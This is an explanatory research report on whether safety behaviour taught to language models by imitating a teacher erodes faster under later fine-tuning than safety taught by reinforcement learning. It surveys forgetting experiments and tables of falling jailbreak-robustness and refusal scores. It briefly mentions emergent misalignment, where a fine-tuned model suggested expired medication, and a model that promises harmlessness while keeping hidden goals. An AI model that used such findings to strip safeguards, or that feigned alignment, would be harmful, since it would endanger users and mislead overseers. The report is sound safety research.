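# Is safety learned by imitating a teacher easier to erase than safety learned by reinforcement learning?

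## Background: two ways to teach a safety policy, and what it means for safety to be fragile

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. Pretraining does not teach the model which requests to refuse, so developers teach it this afterwards, in post-training. They often work from a safety policy, a document that sets out which requests to refuse, which to answer with care, and what a good response looks like in each case.

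Developers teach models a safety policy mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to predict example answers token by token. If a teacher model wrote those answers for a student model to imitate, the procedure is called supervised distillation. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

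Safety training is rarely the last training a model goes through. Its developer may later teach it mathematics or tool use, and anyone who downloads open weights can fine-tune them on any data. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a paper on moving safety from one model to another, describes how a model's safety can decay under later training even when the new data are benign. This report is about whether safety learned by imitating a teacher decays faster than safety learned from reward. Most of the evidence cited by people who think it does is about a different question, and explaining why requires some definitions.

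### The two objectives

Each method comes down to one formula, and Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the two side by side. SFT minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{SFT}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\beta}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives to the answer $y$, and $\pi_\beta$ stands for whoever wrote the example answers. The loss is small when the model would probably have written those answers itself. RL minimizes

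$$\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

In RL, the answers come from the model $\pi$ itself. Each answer has a weight $A(x,y)$, called the advantage, which compares its reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt. GRPO, a common RL algorithm, computes this weight by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model answers a harmful request four times, refusing twice and complying twice, and the grader gives 1 for a refusal and 0 for compliance. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each refusal gets a weight of +1 and each compliant answer gets −1. The update then shifts probability from compliance to refusal. If the model had complied all four times, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from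 the prompt, which is one practical reason to run some SFT first.

RL doesn't need negative weights to differ from ordinary SFT. If correct answers get a weight of 1 and all others get 0, RL becomes SFT on the model's own correct answers, as Shenfeld and colleagues note. The remaining difference is that the model wrote the training text itself.

*Large Language Model Post-Training*, a survey by Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), calls training on-policy when the text comes from the current model and off-policy when it comes from anywhere else: human experts, a teacher model, or an earlier version of the same model. (The older terms "online" and "offline" describe something related but separate, which is whether fresh data keep arriving during training.) Off-policy text can show a model behaviour that it would not yet produce, while on-policy training corrects the model in the situations its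 own writing leads to. Ordinary SFT is off-policy and ordinary RL is on-policy, so comparing them usually changes both the source of the text and the scoring. Preference optimization, of which DPO is the best-known example, falls between SFT and RL. It trains on pairs of better and worse answers, usually from a fixed collection, without scoring answers during training.

One more quantity comes up constantly. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

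$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and its value depends on the direction of the comparison. If a model refuses some request 20% of the time before safety training and 95% of the time after, and "refuse" and "comply" are the only outcomes counted, the divergence is about 1.91 nats from the old model to the new one and about 1.34 nats from the new to the old. Shenfeld and colleagues call the first forward KL and the second reverse KL.

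### Distilling a written policy

A safety policy can run to many pages, and putting all of it in front of every conversation is slow and expensive. Context distillation moves its effect into the weights. For a safety policy it works like this:

1. Take a prompt, say a request for help with forging a prescription.
2. Put the relevant part of the policy in front of the prompt and let the teacher answer. With the rules in view, the teacher declines.
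3. Check the answer against the policy and throw it out if it fails. (Some pipelines skip this.)
4. Delete the policy, keeping the bare request and the answer.
5. Fine-tune the student to give that answer to the bare request.

Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, gave the method a general form. Writing $c$ for the policy, the student maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_{teacher}(\cdot \mid c,\,x)}\left[\log P_{student}(y \mid x)\right]$$

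which is the SFT objective again, with $\pi_\beta$ now a model that can see $c$. In classical distillation, teacher and student are different networks. Here they start as the same network, and all of the learning comes from the difference between their prompts.

Snell and colleagues measured how much of a prompt's effect distillation passes on to a student, using ten language tasks and scoring answers by their overlap with reference answers. The teacher, with instructions and examples in its prompt, scored 43.4. The student, which saw only the raw input, scored 9.0 before distillation and 34.7 after it, so it gained about three quarters of the difference. To test whether a second round of distillation could overwrite the first, they taught a model to link four index numbers to four tasks, shuffled the links, and distilled again. In the better of two set-ups, the model then averaged 70% accuracy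 when given the right new index and 16% when given a wrong one. New training that directly contradicts distilled instructions can therefore overwrite them. The experiment didn't include RL, so it doesn't show whether distilled instructions are easier to overwrite than behavior learned by RL.

A student can learn to imitate a teacher using text written by either of them. The method is off-policy if the teacher writes the answer and on-policy if the student does. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) expresses both variants in one formula, which averages the per-token divergence between a teacher that is given the context and a student that is not. The off-policy method has a known weakness, exposure bias, in which the student practises continuing the teacher's sentences but has to continue its own in use. *On-Policy Context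 Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses the on-policy method, in which the student answers without the context and training reduces the reverse KL between it and the context-aware teacher. "Imitation" and "off-policy" are therefore not synonyms, although the two usually occur together in safety work.

### Why pure cases are rare

The best-known industrial use of the idea is deliberative alignment, which Melody Guan and colleagues developed for OpenAI's o-series models (*Deliberative alignment*, 2024). These models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data. It then put the relevant safety specification into the system prompt, generated answers whose reasoning cites the specification, filtered them with a reward model that was also given the specification, and removed the system prompts. SFT on the resulting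 data taught the model both the content of the rules and how to reason over them. OpenAI then used RL, with the same reward model supplying part of the reward, to train the model to use its reasoning better.

This pipeline trains a model with context distillation and then with RL, so calling the model's safety "SFT safety" or "RL safety" would be a guess.

Researchers outside OpenAI have copied the recipe with open models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used reasoning models of up to 70 billion parameters to teach separate student models of 0.5 to 14 billion. The researchers discarded the policies, filtered the answers with a safety classifier, ran SFT through LoRA (which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed), and finished with GRPO. The students still gave some unsafe answers, both after SFT and after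 RL, and on those answers their internal states stayed closer to those of the original, unaligned student. This hints that safety may be fragile, because the old behaviour is still there to return to. However, the paper aimed to improve sampling at the time of use, and its result doesn't show whether the contribution of SFT or RL would be erased first.

SFT followed by RL is the normal order well beyond safety training; *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, by Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, describes it as the standard pipeline. In one model family, safety behavior seems to be mostly in place before RL. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, gave them only SFT, and compared them with the production models. Scores on the safety benchmarks were remarkably similar. The team had expected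 a different result and warns against extending the finding to other model families. The comparison also can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of SFT, and it doesn't test what happens after further fine-tuning.

### Three claims that sound like one

People who expect RL safety to last longer tend to draw on two findings about RL, and neither is about how long anything lasts.

The forgetting claim is that when a model learns something new, RL does less damage than SFT to what the model could already do. *RL's Razor* is the usual reference. The generalization claim is that behaviour learned by RL carries over better to unfamiliar situations. Its slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), which compared the methods on text and visual tasks with changed rules. The RL runs in that paper started from a model already trained with SFT, because RL needed the stable output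 format that SFT supplies. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) accepts the general pattern but notes that SFT on a teacher's distilled answers, the case of interest here, can sometimes match or beat RL.

The durability claim is that behaviour a model learned by RL survives later training better than behaviour it learned by imitation. Only this claim is relevant to whether imitated safety is easier to erase.

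Evidence that RL causes less forgetting doesn't show that safety learned by RL is more durable, even though RL moves the model less and its changes therefore seem gentler and better fitted to what was there before. Forgetting studies vary the method of the *new* training and measure old abilities, whereas a durability study varies the method of the *earlier* training, keeps the new training the same, and measures how much of what the earlier training installed remains. Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracks how far the new training moves the model in KL. If that rule holds for safety too, it implies that the later training matters, but it has no term for how the safety was learned. One could even argue that safety learned by RL is easier to erase, because a model that moved less to become safe has less distance to move back.

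Generalization is also easy to confuse with resistance to erasure. A generalization test changes the prompts but not the weights, so it doesn't measure whether a behaviour survives later training. The two are easy to confuse because a behaviour that holds up across unfamiliar prompts looks like a rule rather than a memorized phrase, and rules seem harder to remove. The word "robust" can refer to either property. *Beyond SFT* (2025) concludes that SFT alone is not enough for robust safety in reasoning models and that RL does better, because SFT's safety gains depend heavily on the dataset and often reduce reasoning ability. Both of these reasons could be true even if a few hours of later fine-tuning erased the RL-trained safety.

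This question reflects an older suspicion that SFT teaches only surface behaviour. One version of the argument, which circulates among alignment researchers, holds that training a model to promise good behaviour is a poor substitute for rewarding good behaviour throughout training. Suppose a very capable model has arbitrary goals. SFT could almost certainly get it to print any chosen text, including a promise to be harmless, but might not change its goals at all. If a perfectly accurate reward had instead been applied to everything a model did from the start of training, that model would probably act roughly as the reward's designers intended.

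The two imagined models differ in far more than training method, so comparing them gives the intuition only limited support. One gets a little narrow training at the end, while the other is trained throughout its life, in every situation. A little RL at the end might be just as shallow. SFT can also have effects well beyond the task it trains. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reproduced an effect known as emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting expired medication to a user who mentioned being bored. *Can Native Safety Travel?* also applies its claim of shallowness to safety post-training in general, including RL and preference optimization.

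### Measuring durability

*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) uses "handoff" for the point where one round of training ends and the next begins. Models with the same score at handoff can differ in how well they keep it through later training. Sheikh trained two copies of a model on correct solutions to mathematics problems. One was trained on a few hundred texts about eight times each, and the other on thousands of texts once each. Both solved about 95% of test problems at handoff. After one pass of ordinary, unrelated instruction tuning, the first copy's score had dropped to 86.0%, while the second's had not changed.

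He and colleagues apply the same lesson when they judge attempts to remove a bad behaviour. They measure how well the removal works at once, how far the behaviour comes back after more training (durability), and how the model's general ability changes. They test durability under two kinds of later training, one on the data that originally caused the bad behaviour and one on benign reasoning examples.

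To compare methods that start from different levels, it helps to express durability as a retained share, the part of the safety gain at handoff that is still there later:

$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\text{safety after later training} - \text{safety before safety training}}{\text{safety at handoff} - \text{safety before safety training}}$$

Suppose a model gives safe answers 20% of the time. Two teams each apply their own safety training to a copy, and then both copies go through the same fine-tuning.

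| | Before safety training | At handoff | After later training | Gain at handoff | Gain left | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 95% | 60% | 75 points | 40 points | 53% |
| Model B | 20% | 85% | 70% | 65 points | 50 points | 77% |

Model A looked safer at handoff and was the less durable of the two.

In this example, the raw loss (35 points against 15) leads to the same conclusion as the retained share, but the two measures can disagree. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained one copy of a model on stock refusals and another on answers that explain what is wrong with the particular request, then fine-tuned both on benign instructions. The rate of harmful answers rose from 49.3% to 74.8% with stock refusals and from 28.8% to 58.7% with explanations, a slightly larger increase. Their main results do not give the rate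 before safety training, so the exact retained shares cannot be calculated, but the share is higher for explanations at any possible starting rate. If the model answered harmfully 80% of the time before safety training, the shares are 17% for stock refusals and 42% for explanations; if it always did, they are 50% and 58%.

Retained share has three limitations. It becomes erratic when the gain at handoff was small. It also depends on the later training as well as the safety method. Sheikh's drilled model fell to 59.3% accuracy after a harsher round of later training, which lasted only 20 updates, against 267 in the ordinary round, but used three times the learning rate. Finally, retained share measures behaviour, and behaviour that has disappeared may take little training to restore. After the harsher round, the drilled model regained almost all of its lost accuracy from five updates on 160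 new examples.

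## Experiments on which method makes a model forget what it already knew

In forgetting experiments, researchers test a finished model on a range of abilities, teach a new task to some copies with SFT and to others with RL, and then test the old abilities again. The comparison is informative only if the copies learn the new task about equally well, because a model that learned nothing new would keep all its old abilities.

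Shenfeld and colleagues tested which method causes more forgetting on three language tasks and one robot task. In the language tasks, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, learned to solve mathematics problems, answer chemistry questions or call software tools. Six standard benchmarks measured its old abilities: common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following, working out what a pronoun refers to, and writing code. None of them tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. In the robot task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to pick up a can, and the researchers checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

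For mathematics, the SFT copies imitated answers from DeepSeek R1, a much larger reasoning model. The researchers had it write up to 16 answers to each problem and kept one that reached the right result. They used GPT-4o in the same way for chemistry. SFT on these two tasks is therefore supervised distillation from an outside teacher, which is fairly close to learning safety by imitating a teacher. The researchers trained the RL copies with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

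Forgetting depends heavily on settings such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each update) and the batch size (how many examples each update averages over). Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models, using a grid of settings that allows 80 combinations for SFT and ten for RL. For each method they drew a Pareto frontier, a curve showing the best old-ability score available at each level of new-task accuracy. RL's frontier was nearly flat, while SFT's sloped down, most steeply in mathematics, where even small gains in new-task accuracy came with sharp losses of old ability. In chemistry and tool use, SFT kept some old ability at modest new-task accuracy but lost it quickly near the highest accuracy it reached. The paper shows the gap between the methods as curves and doesn't give a single number for it.

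In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) taught Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions, or solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The SFT models imitated correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and the RL models trained with GRPO. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the new task in percentage points, and "drop" is the average loss across the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. A negative drop is an improvement.

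| Model | New task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
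| Qwen 2.5 7B | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

In the two instruction-following rows, SFT forgot more than GRPO but also learned more, whereas in Countdown it learned less and forgot far more. Chen and colleagues also used AlpacaEval, which tests ordinary conversation by measuring how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. Llama 3.1 8B won 41.6% of the time before training, 42.0% after RL on Countdown, and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The zero win rate seems to reflect a model that no longer writes conversational answers more than one that has lost knowledge.

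### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues wanted one quantity that would predict forgetting under any training method. Running RL to convergence on a language model takes a lot of compute, so they did most of the search on a toy problem. A small network first learned to recognize items of clothing and to label handwritten digits as even or odd by naming any digit of the right parity. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. As in language tasks, many different answers are equally correct. One SFT version labelled every even digit "0" and every odd digit "1", a second spread each group over two labels, and RL rewarded any label of the right parity.

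With roughly 500 runs per method, forgetting fell on a single curve when plotted against KL(base‖new), the forward KL from the starting network to the trained one, measured on the digit task. The curve accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. Reverse KL accounted for 93%, and measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for between 34% and 58%. In the language models, the same kind of curve with forward KL accounted for 71%.

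If forgetting depends on how far training moves a network from its starting behavior, SFT on the right labels should cause as little forgetting as RL. The researchers tested this by calculating, for each image, the distribution over labels that is always correct and as close as possible to the starting network's own. SFT on labels drawn from this "oracle" distribution caused less forgetting than RL. They also trained an SFT student on labels generated by an RL-trained network, and the student matched its teacher on both tasks. In this toy setting, the amount of forgetting depended on the teacher's labels, and imitation itself did not add to it.

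Other researchers have found that KL predicts forgetting less reliably. Across their models and tasks, Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions. When they taught general knowledge to Llama 3.2 1B, SFT on the 70B teacher's answers produced a higher KL than SFT on the model's own initial answers (48.4 against 39.3) but caused less forgetting (28.9 points against 34.6). *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and an often negative one on another, though with six runs per combination of model and task. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), KL was associated with forgetting under a method that trains by randomly perturbing the weights, but not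 under GRPO. The GRPO result is weak evidence because those runs kept their accuracy on old tasks fairly steady, leaving little forgetting to predict.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves an upper bound on an old task's loss in terms of KL measured on that task's prompts. A small KL on the new task's prompts gives the same protection only when the two sets of prompts are similar. Shenfeld and colleagues measure KL on the new task because nobody can list every old one, and this was good enough across their experiments. But mathematics problems and requests for help with a crime are not much alike, so a small KL on the mathematics problems doesn't guarantee that the model will keep refusing the requests.

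### Why on-policy training stays close

RL's small movements have a fairly simple explanation, which Shenfeld and colleagues turn into a theorem. Let $p$ be the starting model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $S$ the set of right answers. Any policy $q$ that always answers correctly satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)) - \ln p(S)$$

where $p(\cdot \mid S)$ is the starting distribution with the wrong answers struck out and the rest scaled up to sum to one. The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q$ equals $p(\cdot \mid S)$. So the nearest always-correct policy is the model's own set of right answers, in their old proportions.

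RL with a reward of 1 or 0 moves the model towards this policy. The model samples answers and the wrong ones get no weight, so the correct ones follow $p(\cdot \mid S)$. The update then moves the network towards that distribution, as far as the network can represent it. Shenfeld and colleagues show that repeating these two steps converges to the policy with the smallest reverse KL, KL(new‖base), among the always-correct policies the network can represent.

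Suppose a model gives right answer A with probability 0.20, a different right answer B with probability 0.05, and wrong answers the remaining 0.75.

| Policy | A | B | Wrong | KL(new‖base) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Own right answers, old proportions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.39 nats |
| Always A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.61 nats |
| Copy of a teacher who always writes B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 nats |

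The last three policies are all perfect at the task. The first of them has a KL divergence of $\ln 4$ from the starting policy, because each right answer became four times as likely. Copying the teacher gives a divergence of $\ln 20$, because B went from 0.05 to 1. The extra 1.61 nats come from matching the teacher's preference for B and don't improve accuracy. Ordinary SFT would have taken the student to the nearest perfect policy if the teacher had written A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. The oracle labels are based on this idea.

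The theorem and the table use reverse KL, while the empirical predictor and the definition of the oracle use forward KL. In this example, the forward KL to any perfect policy is infinite because the starting model gives probability 0.75 to answers that the perfect policy never produces. Real networks don't reach zero probability. If both trained policies leave 1% on wrong answers, and the copying student also leaves 1% on A, the forward KL is 2.89 nats for the policy that keeps the old proportions and 3.69 for the student. The order is the same as with reverse KL, but the gap is smaller.

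The proof also relies on conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. The policies must form an exponential family, a mathematically convenient class of distributions, and each update must be close to exact. Shenfeld and colleagues admit this and offer the theorem as an explanation of a tendency. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different mathematical model, in which RL without a KL penalty ends up always choosing whichever valid option was most likely at the start. In the example, that means always answering A, which is 1.61 nats from the starting model, a little farther than the minimum but still much closer than the teacher's B.

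Both groups then checked that training on the model's own text, and not some other part of RL, is responsible for the reduced forgetting. On the chemistry task, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods that differ in whether they train on the model's own text and whether they push the model away from wrong answers. A stripped-down RL method that only reinforces right answers behaved like GRPO. SimPO, a preference method that trains on right and wrong answers from an outside source, behaved like SFT. Chen and colleagues removed GRPO's KL penalty and found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except for Llama models on instruction following. They also replaced GRPO with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, which learned less but forgot nearly as little in most cases.

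Chen and colleagues used simulations with simple bell curves to explain why RL forgets less than SFT. The effect is surprising because RL minimizes reverse KL, which tends to concentrate probability on one part of the target, while SFT minimizes forward KL, which tends to spread it over the whole target. One might therefore expect RL to abandon old knowledge faster. When the policy was a single bell curve, it had to leave the old knowledge to reach the new task, and SFT did forget slightly less (a loss of 0.64 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is complete overlap with the old knowledge). When the policy had two humps, one for old knowledge and one free to move, RL moved the second hump to the new task and barely changed the first, while SFT took probability from the old hump and lost 0.12. A language model with many abilities is presumably more like the second case. Even with two humps, though,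 RL began to forget when the researchers put the new task farther away.

The result of a simulation like this depends on the target each method is given. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar two-part model in which the RL target includes the old behaviour and the SFT data contain only the new. SFT then keeps none of the old behaviour unless the trainer mixes old examples into the data, and the share it keeps equals the share mixed in. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) makes the fair objection to one theory of this kind that the two objectives have different targets, so the comparison isn't purely between methods.

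Chen and colleagues tested how recent the model's own text must be to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers the model wrote before training, which they call Self-SFT, caused severe forgetting. When the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached the same accuracy as ordinary SFT with mild or no forgetting. SFT on text from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

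Self-SFT's failure is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Correct answers from the starting model are samples from $p(\cdot \mid S)$, the nearest always-correct policy, so a student that learned that distribution faithfully would move no further from the starting model than necessary. Yet on general knowledge, Self-SFT moved Llama 3.2 1B about ten times as far as GRPO did (39.3 against 4.1) and lowered its old ability by 34.6 points, against 0.3 for GRPO. Something in the training moved the model well past its target. The combination of up to five answers per prompt, two passes through the data, and the learning rate of 0.0001 used for models of this size may have been too aggressive.

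### How much of the gap is the learning rate

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from how researchers choose its settings. Researchers usually try several settings and keep whichever scores best on the new task. If two settings score almost the same on that task but one makes the model forget much more, researchers can end up choosing the worse one for a fraction of a point.

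Their clearest example is the tool-use task on Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct. SFT at a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 64 raised tool-use accuracy from 41.24% to 67.35% and lowered the average of six old benchmarks from 64.97% to 54.26%. SFT at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a batch size of 16 scored 1.03 points lower than the first setting on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, and 9.27 points higher on the old benchmarks. Most of the damage at the first setting was to instruction following, which fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, and to code, which fell from 64.0% to 47.4%. General knowledge fell by about one point.

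Joshi and colleagues then revisited Chen and colleagues' experiments. They reran SFT with the learning rate in the released training script, reran GRPO, and added an SFT run with a lower learning rate and a smaller batch. Each cell below gives the change on the new task, then the average change on the old tasks, which include the two safety tests.

| Model and new task | SFT, script's learning rate | SFT, gentler settings | GRPO |
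|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general knowledge | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instruction following | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, previously SFT's worst case, the 33-point loss disappears and SFT matches GRPO. The other rows are more favorable to RL. GRPO learned more than the gentler SFT run in the second and third rows, and it kept old abilities better in both comparisons on the 1B model. But the remaining differences are only a few points, down from twenty or thirty in the original comparison.

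Chen and colleagues had also tried Self-SFT at a tenth of the default learning rate. The model forgot less but never reached the same accuracy, even with ten passes instead of two. Joshi and colleagues used a different source of text and also cut the batch size, which gives the model many more small updates per pass. Either difference might explain the disagreement. It's also unclear what learning rate the original 8B runs used. The paper lists 0.000005 for models of that size, without separating SFT from RL, but the rate in the released SFT script is ten times higher.

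The objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues, whose frontiers compare the best trade-offs each method found and whose SFT grid already included a learning rate of 0.00001 with a batch size of 16. Still, the two groups disagree about SFT on the same chemistry benchmark, which both ran with Qwen 2.5 models of 7 and 14 billion parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues found that high chemistry accuracy required substantial forgetting at every size, while Joshi and colleagues got a 34.6-point gain on the 7B model for an average loss of 1.4 points. Pushing for the best chemistry score added 2.2 points but lost another 7.1 points elsewhere, so perhaps the two groups are describing different parts of the same curve, on which the last few points of accuracy bring the most forgetting.

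Gentle settings don't always prevent SFT from causing forgetting. With the settings that best balanced learning and forgetting, the 7B model gained 23.3 points on US bar exam questions but lost 9.9 points on its earlier abilities, and its mathematics score alone fell by about 19. With forgetting limited to at most 3 points, SFT gained only 7.3 points, while self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy form of imitation, gained 18.5.

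Joshi and colleagues also found no warning sign that a trainer could watch for without testing old abilities. Neither the size of the weight changes nor the loss on the new task distinguished the catastrophic runs from the harmless ones. Weight change was also a poor predictor of forgetting in the toy experiments.

Taken together, these results suggest that RL probably does cause less forgetting than SFT, but the advantage is smaller than the early comparisons suggested. It is also partly a matter of convenience, because RL causes little forgetting by default, while SFT has to be tuned to do the same.

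### Which old abilities SFT removes

Two models can lose the same amount on average and lose quite different things. Cheng and colleagues offer a theory of which abilities go. They treat each response as having two stages. The model first picks a strategy, such as algebraic derivation or exhaustive search, and then carries it out. Training on one set of problems changes the choice of strategy on others, to the extent that the model represents the problems in similar ways. Writing $z$ for a strategy, $x'$ for an old prompt, $x_i$ for the training prompts and $c(x', x_i)$ for the overlap between two prompts, the model after $t$ steps of RL satisfies

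$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x',\,x_i)}$$

If RL increases the odds of derivation over search by a factor of 10 on one training problem, and that problem's overlap with an old task is 0.1, the same odds on the old task rise by a factor of $10^{0.1}$, or about 1.26.

According to the theory, RL reinforces every strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only the ones the teacher used. Suppose that on some old task the starting model chooses derivation 50% of the time, search 30% and guessing 20%, and that only search works there. The training problems are similar, but both derivation and search solve them. In the long run, RL eliminates guessing and keeps the other two in the same ratio, so search rises to 37.5%. If the teacher always uses derivation, SFT reduces search to zero, and the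 model can no longer do the old task.

RL can do the same damage. It would also have removed search if only derivation had worked on the training problems. In the experiments accompanying the theory, RL on mathematics lowered Qwen3-14B's tool-use score from 30.9% to 22.7%. This was partly because the model simulated the rest of the interaction after making the correct tool call.

How closely the teacher resembles the student should also matter, because a similar teacher demonstrates strategies that the student already favours. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Gemma student on the same 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B. Gemma got worse on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, while Qwen got worse on ten and better on four. The comparison included only one student from each family, so it illustrates the idea more than it tests it.

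The theoretical result for SFT describes training that has run to convergence. Two passes at a low learning rate stop well short of that, so the theory is compatible with the mild forgetting that Joshi and colleagues observed. It does not predict how close a particular run will get to convergence.

### Safety scores in the same experiments

Two of these papers report safety separately, using the same two tests. WildJailbreak measures robustness to prompts that disguise a harmful request, and WildGuardTest measures refusal of harmful prompts. Higher scores are better on both. The Qwen 2.5 rows come from Joshi and colleagues, with settings chosen to balance gain against forgetting. The other rows come from Cheng and colleagues.

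| Model | New training | WildJailbreak, before → after | WildGuardTest, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT, chemistry | 21.5 → 18.0 | 77.2 → 75.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT, tool use | 21.5 → 17.6 | 77.2 → 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | SFT, bar exam | 21.5 → 10.7 | 77.2 → 65.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | SFT, chemistry | 32.8 → 24.9 | 79.8 → 77.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | SFT, tool use | 32.8 → 26.6 | 79.8 → 78.2 |
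| Qwen 2.5 14B | SFT, bar exam | 32.8 → 15.2 | 79.8 → 73.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT, mathematics | 29.4 → 3.9 | 74.0 → 24.5 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RL, mathematics | 29.4 → 21.0 | 74.0 → 66.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | SFT, mathematics | 27.3 → 6.2 | 77.1 → 48.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | RL, mathematics | 27.3 → 25.6 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

Jailbreak robustness fell more than the averages suggest. Chemistry training lowered the 14B model's average score across all nine old abilities by 1.3 points, but lowered its WildJailbreak score by 7.9 points, or about a quarter. A developer who tuned for average retention would have judged that run a success. On-policy imitation didn't solve the problem. Self-distillation fine-tuning reduced jailbreak robustness more than SFT did in four of the six comparisons.

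The very large gap between SFT and RL in the last four rows probably overstates the difference between the methods. Cheng and colleagues tried only one SFT setting, with a learning rate of 0.00005 and a batch size of 512, and Joshi and colleagues had found severe forgetting at that learning rate with large batches. SFT also improved Qwen's mathematics more than RL did. Qwen's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong secondary-school students, rose from 14.3% to 63.0% with SFT and to 33.1% with RL. Both SFT models scored 0.0% on four-option chemistry questions, where guessing would give about 25%. Presumably they had stopped producing answers in a form the grader could read, and some of the fall in the safety scores may have a similar cause.

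### What the experiments hold fixed

In every pair of runs above, the SFT copy and the RL copy started as the same model, so their existing safety behaviour came from the same training. The Instruct models had been trained with whatever mixture of methods their developers used. Qwen3-14B-Base is the version from before post-training, so it had little deliberate safety training to lose. The results can show which method is less likely to damage a model's refusals while teaching it something else, but not whether refusals learned by imitation are easier to damage than refusals learned by RL.

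If KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, safety learned by imitation would erode faster only if the same later training produced a larger divergence in that model, or if its refusals failed at a smaller one. None of these researchers measured either quantity in models that had learned safety by different methods. Findings that RL disturbs less of a model's internal circuitry, such as those in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), have the same limitation because they also compare the effects of new training on an existing model.

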